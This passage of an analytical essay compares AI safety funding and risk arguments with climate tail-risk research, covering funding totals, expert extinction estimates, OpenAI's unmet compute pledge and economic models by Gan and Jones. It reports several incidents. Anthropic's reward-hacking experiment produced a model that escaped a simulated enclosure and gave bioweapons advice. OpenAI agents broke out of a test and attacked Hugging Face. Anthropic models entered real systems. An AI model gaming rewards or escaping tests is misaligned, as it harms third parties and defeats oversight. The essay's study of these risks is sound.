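Only part of the £27 million is government money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, ARIA and the foundation Schmidt Sciences. Adding the £27 million to the philanthropic and government totals would therefore count some of it twice and include money from the companies whose models the Institute tests.

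### What the laboratories spend on their own safety work

The philanthropic and public totals leave out what the companies developing the most advanced AI models spend on their own safety teams. The surveys count these companies' money only when it goes to outsiders, and those amounts are small. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in 2023, had just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Manifund reports that the fund now seems to be winding down.

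Internal spending could easily be larger than everything outsiders give. A laboratory with 200 safety researchers, at an assumed $1 million each per year, would spend $200 million on staff before paying for any computing. If the four big technology companies reserved a quarter of 1 per cent of this year's new equipment for safety research, that equipment would have cost about $1.8 billion, roughly as much as all the philanthropic funding expected in 2026. These examples are hypothetical, but on assumptions like these the true total could be double the visible one or more.

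An outsider also can't tell from the visible total whether the field is growing. If a laboratory closed a safety team of 100 people and a foundation hired half of them, philanthropic funding would rise while the number of people working on safety fell.

### AI safety as a share of larger totals

Philanthropic commitments and the British institute's planned budget come to about $1.9 billion for 2026. The table compares this with AI investment, with blanks for totals that can't be calculated from these figures. Two rows use narrower comparisons for which both numbers are available.

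| Compared with | Size | AI safety funding as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 0.26% |
| All AI research, public and private | | |
| British public funding for AI research, 2026–2030 | £1.6 billion | 15% (AI Security Institute only) |
| All philanthropy concerned with AI | | |
| Coefficient Giving's grants to all causes, 2026 | About $2 billion | About 50% (its own AI safety commitments) |

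The first share is more than a hundred times geoengineering's share of clean energy investment. It falls to about 0.22 per cent if Coefficient's grants last two years on average, and would rise if it included the laboratories' own work.

That share misleads for the same reasons as the comparison between geoengineering and clean energy. The AI spending is commercial investment that no donor could move into research, and cheaper chips could raise safety's share without any new safety research. It is also unclear what to count as safety funding, because work that makes AI products reliable can also help prevent a catastrophe. For example, a company might train a coding assistant never to delete files without permission. Customers will pay for that, and the same method might help people keep control of a much more capable system. Counting all such work could make the safety total several times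 larger, but excluding it would leave out methods that safety researchers use. A count of academic papers would have the same problem, since a study of why chatbots make false statements could be classed as either safety or product research.

The British figures allow a fairer comparison of research spending. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The AI Security Institute's separate £240 million equals 15 per cent of that, or 22.5 per cent with the extra £120 million if the Institute spends it in the same period. Not all of the Institute's budget goes to research, because it also tests models for the government, and some of the £1.6 billion may fund safety research at universities. The comparison is also a poor guide to spending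 in the rest of the world, because private companies do much of the research on advanced AI.

The missing total for AI philanthropy would include gifts for using AI in medicine, schools or charities, which Manifund does not count. Even without that total, safety's share of AI philanthropy is clearly larger than geoengineering's share of climate philanthropy. If $1.85 billion were only 0.3 per cent of the total, philanthropists would be giving about $600 billion a year to AI, nearly as much as the four companies invest.

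Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). AI safety accounts for about half of that, up from about a third in 2025.

Safety funding is also growing faster than investment in AI. The philanthropic total in Manifund's survey more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, while the four companies' capital spending in the first nine months of the year rose by 93 per cent. If funders meet their targets for 2026, safety funding as a share of capital spending therefore rose by about two thirds. The share still rises if Coefficient's grants are spread over two years.

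### Safety funding that depends on AI profits

Philanthropic funding for AI safety could grow much further if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that AI fortunes might then add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He based this on an estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, and assumed that donors would spend 10 per cent of that each year. The $40 billion would be spread across all causes, but if 5 per cent of it went to AI safety, philanthropic funding for the field would roughly double.

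*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that nobody has committed this money. Stan also worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies would come to depend on what those companies are worth. OpenAI, for example, brought in Redwood Research to help investigate how OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. If groups like Redwood came to rely on donors who hold AI shares, a fall in share prices could reduce their funding just as companies were cutting costs.

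Some funders are trying to stay independent of AI companies. The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient sometimes invests in AI companies to support their safety work. By default, it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it does not profit from companies its policy grants might affect.

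## Which lessons from climate carry over to AI risk

AI safety, like climate tail research, receives a small share of the money in its field. But making AI systems more capable may increase the risk of an AI catastrophe, unlike building wind farms, which reduces the risk of a climate catastrophe. All four views about climate therefore change when applied to AI, some of them considerably.

### Is an AI catastrophe a tail event?

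People in both fields argue that the worst risks are neglected because a terrible outcome is possible, it accounts for much of the expected harm, and little money goes towards preventing it. The worst climate outcomes are unlikely. On a path close to current policies, the chance of warming eventually passing 6 °C is about 3 per cent. Many people who work on AI risk think catastrophe is much more likely than that.

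In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts ran its latest survey of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It published the results in September 2026. The median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5 per cent in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The mean was 18 per cent, and 26 per cent of respondents put the chance at 25 per cent or more. Only a tenth of the 19,874 people invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because they now publish less.

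The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a more precise event, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years because of AI. The table gives the median expert's answers from May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while under rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

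| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI assuming rapid progress, and about 30 per cent assuming slow progress. In the rapid case, all other risks, including climate change, war and pandemics, made up the remaining third.

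Some safety researchers give higher figures. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 per cent, which he calls "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, says about 50 per cent (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers extinction the most likely outcome (Scripps News, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). By contrast, Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence,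 says we are "very far away" from such dangers and worries more about an escaped virus (Broad and Metz, *AI could possibly end humanity*).

The numbers are hard to compare because they refer to different events and dates. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative also estimated a 10 per cent chance, but of an event that kills more than a million people or costs over $100 billion in the next five years if nobody adds safeguards. An expensive cyberattack could meet that definition without threatening civilisation.

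Even so, climate scientists largely agree on the central forecast and argue about how quickly the probability falls for more extreme outcomes, while AI researchers disagree about whether catastrophe is a remote possibility or the expected result. For anyone who accepts a 10 per cent chance of extinction, that estimate is enough to justify spending to reduce the risk, without Weitzman's theorem about fat tails.

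The evidence behind the AI estimates is also weaker. Scientists narrowed the range for climate sensitivity by combining partly independent kinds of evidence. The survey respondents mostly read the same papers and watch the same products, so averaging 1,489 of their opinions is less accurate than averaging 1,489 independent observations. The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, which shows how quickly such opinions can change.

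About 70 per cent of the AI researchers who responded to the 2023 survey wanted safety research to have higher priority, according to DailyAI. As in climate, that does not show how much good another dollar of funding would do.

### Whether the worst cases get too much attention

Some sceptics argue that talk of doomsday distracts people from harms AI is already causing and could lead to rules that favour large companies over small ones, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the bigger danger is that a few companies will control the AI systems through which people get their information.

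This resembles Burgess and colleagues' worry that climate catastrophe crowds out more likely futures, but it concerns public debate and regulation more than research. Burgess and colleagues could point to thousands of papers that used very high emission scenarios. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety, and much of that work is not about extinction, so it is harder to argue that AI researchers already study the worst cases enough.

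Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic objection. She told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove, and many predictions of extinction aren't detailed enough for that. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts a common scenario in which an AI system designs a deadly virus. Making the virus would require the right ingredients, temperatures and sequence of steps, and one mistake could ruin it.

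Researchers cannot test a prediction of extinction directly, but they can test some of the steps that might lead to it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score during training without doing the task properly. The company trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed this kind of cheating, then put it through simulated cybersecurity tests. The model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack other simulated systems. It would also give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

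Climate scientists cannot run this kind of controlled comparison because they have no second Earth. The experiment supports the claim that flawed training can lead a model to attempt harm. However, Anthropic ran it on its own models, and another AI system simulated the results of every action. The experiment also doesn't show how often a real model would succeed or how much damage it would do.

### Why AI investment is not like building a wind farm

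The climate view that ordinary spending already protects against the worst cases changes the most when applied to AI. Keeping greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million instead of 700 lowers the chance of warming beyond 6 °C by proportionally much more than it lowers the central forecast. Most AI investment, by contrast, pays to build and run more capable systems, which are the source of the danger.

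*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) adapts a method from environmental economics to AI risk. In climate models of this kind, the risk of catastrophe depends on a stock that people control, such as carbon dioxide in the air. Gan uses two stocks: capability, which raises the risk, and safety knowledge, which lowers all the risk that remains.

In the model, some risk accumulates every month that a dangerous system is in use, and some comes from each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Slowing development therefore has a drawback that emission cuts do not have, because it exposes people to each system for longer. In an invented example, a system adds 1 percentage point of risk a month and the next step adds 5 points. Taking twenty months over the step instead of ten raises the total from 15 to 25 points. The delay reduces the total risk only if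 researchers learn enough in the extra time to cut those 25 points by more than 40 per cent.

In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory gives half of its computing power to capability research, 45 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety research, and has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Gan took the inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the results as conditional on that scenario, not as estimates of the real risk.

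The model also compares taking the extra computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. Slower research delays improvements in the service customers get. If the laboratory could hand its research computers over to customers as soon as development ends, that delay is a large loss, and today's customers should usually give up the computing power. If the computers could not be handed over, taking the power from research loses less. Taking it from research also loses less in Gan's model when research uses more than about 64 per cent of the computing power, even if customers could use all the freed capacity. In one laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of spending on computing went to something other than paying customers.

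Ordinary AI investment may also reduce the danger. AI companies need products they can control, because a bank will not buy an assistant that ignores instructions. Safety researchers also need advanced models to study. In 2024 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for rigorous testing, tight feedback and "harmony of safety and capabilities" (Kahn, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). Some economists argue that faster progress could bring safety sooner, according to a review in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025).

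Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. In February 2026 its staff discarded three days of training on a new model after noticing signs of reward hacking. A model that cheats is a bad product and may be dangerous, so the company had both commercial and safety reasons to act. But by spring it was producing training exercises faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes to the exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them.

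Commercial pressure works best on faults that customers notice. An AI system that behaved well in every test and caused harm only once it could escape control would sell well until then. Mainstream AI spending therefore addresses part of the risk, but it also makes AI more capable, and nobody has shown that the safety benefits outweigh the added danger. In climate, nobody has to make that comparison, because a wind farm does not also increase warming.

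### Does safety research speed up deployment?

Critics of geoengineering fear that research on it will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Critics of AI safety research similarly argue that it makes dangerous systems easier to sell and lets companies claim that somebody is dealing with the problem. Safety research can also improve capabilities directly. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

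Moral hazard could cancel the benefit of a safer method. If a new method cuts the risk from each use of an AI system by 30 per cent, and companies respond by increasing the number of risky uses by 43 per cent, the total risk is almost unchanged (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1). The climate experiments on moral hazard don't help to estimate this response because they tested members of the public, whereas executives decide when to release a model.

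Safety staff at the laboratories can reply that if the company would build the same system without them, their departure would leave it less safe. Nanda says he would leave DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk, SMARTmania reports. His colleague Mary Phuong, however, invites people to be suspicious of what she says because the laboratory pays her. Irving thinks companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another to slow down, and that one of them could simply stop. If he is right, building the system anyway is partly a choice by the companies that employ the safety staff.

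The charge also supports a different remedy for AI than for geoengineering. Geoengineering's critics can ask for research to end because emission cuts remain available. Ending AI safety research while companies kept building more capable systems would remove a protection but leave the danger. Someone who accepts the charge has better reason to ask for limits on deployment, or for safety research that does not depend on the companies' money.

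### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Crowding out is easier to see in AI than in climate, because safety teams share computers with the people who build products. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to this much. Managers reviewed how computing power was allocated every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for more. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team had received only 1 to 2 per cent of the company's computing power.

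One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the end of the four years. The promise was also based on the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total doubled every year, 5 per cent of the 2023 amount would be 2.5 per cent of the total after one year and about 0.6 per cent after three. OpenAI has since said the commitment was to AI safety in general, not to that team. But if the team had only 1 or 2 per cent in its first year, it received less than even the 5 per cent reading implies.

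These reports come mostly from people who spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But they fit Popp and Newell's finding that new energy research displaced old research mainly within companies. A promise of a share of some past total is weak protection against such displacement. A contract for a fixed number of chips each month would be harder to reinterpret.

### Safety work at the laboratories in 2026

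Two years later, in early April 2026, Anthropic moved resources in the other direction by temporarily reassigning about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work.

In this effort, Anthropic's security staff were responding to a new model, Mythos, which was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and to the growing number of AI agents inside the company. The effort began before the best-known unauthorised actions by Anthropic's models came to light, so those incidents cannot have caused it. The growth of mainstream AI work therefore drew people into security. Myers found that biomedical scientists needed about $4 million to change direction substantially, but a company can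 reassign software engineers whose skills already fit the task.

The amount of work was modest, fewer than 40 person-years if all 150 engineers stayed for three months. Much of it protected Anthropic's models and its customers' data from theft, which is only part of preventing a catastrophe. The work also missed the weakness that mattered in July, the tests that outside firms run on Anthropic's models.

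In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its records and found three cases in which its models had entered real computer systems because an outside tester had left an internet connection open. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training exercises. It also built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, and asked outside testers to adopt stricter rules. By the end of August, most of the training had resumed.

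OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the attack. An accident at one company led to safety work at several organisations, much as a visible failure of climate policy drew people to geoengineering. Anthropic changed its procedures within weeks, though, whereas an ice sheet may cross its threshold decades before anyone sees the full damage. But companies learn this way only from accidents they survive. They also describe their own responses, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the safety work would have happened anyway.

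### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones treats the risk like a deadly disease. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of them. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be justified. "Spending" here means any consumption people give up, so it could include the cost of introducing AI more slowly as well as research budgets.

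The model has these main inputs:

| Input | Main case | Range in Jones's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if society spends nothing | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of one life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
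| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

If society spends a share *s* of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining chance of extinction in the main case is

1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5¹⁰ˢ).

In Jones's model, half of the risk remains however much is spent, and each full year's worth of GDP spent halves the rest. The model's optimal share of GDP to spend is 15.8 per cent, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

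The best share changes considerably when inputs are varied one at a time. It is 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is half as large and 23.2 per cent if it is twice as large. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the share is 5.9 per cent. Valuing one future generation as large as today's population raises it to 29.5 per cent. In 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table, the average share was 8.1 per cent. A third of the simulations gave a share of zero, usually because they combined a low risk with ineffective spending.

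These shares seem too high when converted to dollars. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so 15.8 per cent is roughly $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over ten years. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million, so the cost is about four times the benefit. The likely reason is that the model's equations count the protection from ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one.

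Counting the cost of all ten years lowers the best share to spend in the main case from 15.8 per cent to zero, because even the first dollar brings only about 42 cents of benefit. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.4 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, the median in the AI Impacts survey, the best share is 15.8 per cent again, because the tenfold risk offsets the tenfold cost. Jones's argument for very large spending can therefore still hold after this correction, but only for people who accept risk estimates well above the 1 per cent he calls conservative.

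The effectiveness of spending is as uncertain as the risk. Nobody has evidence on what spending a year's GDP would achieve, and the model assumes that the first billion dollars and the next work almost equally well. One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion, about 150 times what philanthropists and Britain's AI Security Institute plan to commit in 2026. A research field that already lacks people could not quickly absorb that much money. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly how much to spend.

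Growiec and Prettner reach an even stronger conclusion with a different model. They find that a planner who saw only a 1 per cent risk, in line with LeCun's low estimate, would still give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid it. They call the underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the payment removes the danger completely, so it gives the most that complete safety would be worth rather than the best budget for research that might fail.

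*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* questions the assumption in such models that an AI system with the wrong goals would harm people. The system might gain more from cooperating with people than from harming them, in which case the size of the risk would depend on its incentives. This is another reason not to treat any single probability as settled.

### What the climate comparison supports

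Economists have so far applied methods from climate economics to AI more than conclusions about budgets. Jones says his framework would also suit climate change or asteroids, but does not compare what the world spends on each. Gan borrows the idea of a risk that depends on an accumulating stock. Jones also asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. Like a carbon tax, this would discourage the risky activity as well as raise money, but it would fall equally on chips used for safety work.

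The journalists Broad and Metz draw a looser comparison, listing AI beside climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. They quote James Hammitt, who directs Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, on how people tend to tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. This tendency might lead the public to exaggerate the danger from AI relative to climate change, but it can't explain why many people who build AI systems every day are worried.

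| Lesson from climate | What happens to it in AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A small share of total spending does not prove neglect | Most AI investment is commercial money that donors cannot redirect | Transfers |
| Promised money can go elsewhere within a shared budget | OpenAI's safety team reportedly received far less computing power than promised | Transfers |
| Mainstream work supplies tools and people | Laboratories supply models and engineers, but also control access to them | Transfers in part |
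| Mainstream spending makes the worst cases less likely | Most of it builds the systems that create the risk | Reverses |
| Catastrophe lies in the tail | Many experts give it a chance of 10 per cent or more | Reverses, if they are right |
| Critics can ask for research on the remedy to stop | Stopping safety research alone would leave the danger in place | Reverses |
| Better evidence can narrow the range of risk | Researchers can test parts of the argument, but not the chance of extinction | Unknown |
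| A possible remedy may weaken caution | Safety research may speed up deployment, by an amount nobody has measured | Unknown |
| The best budget depends on what money can achieve | Jones had to assume how effective spending would be | Unknown |
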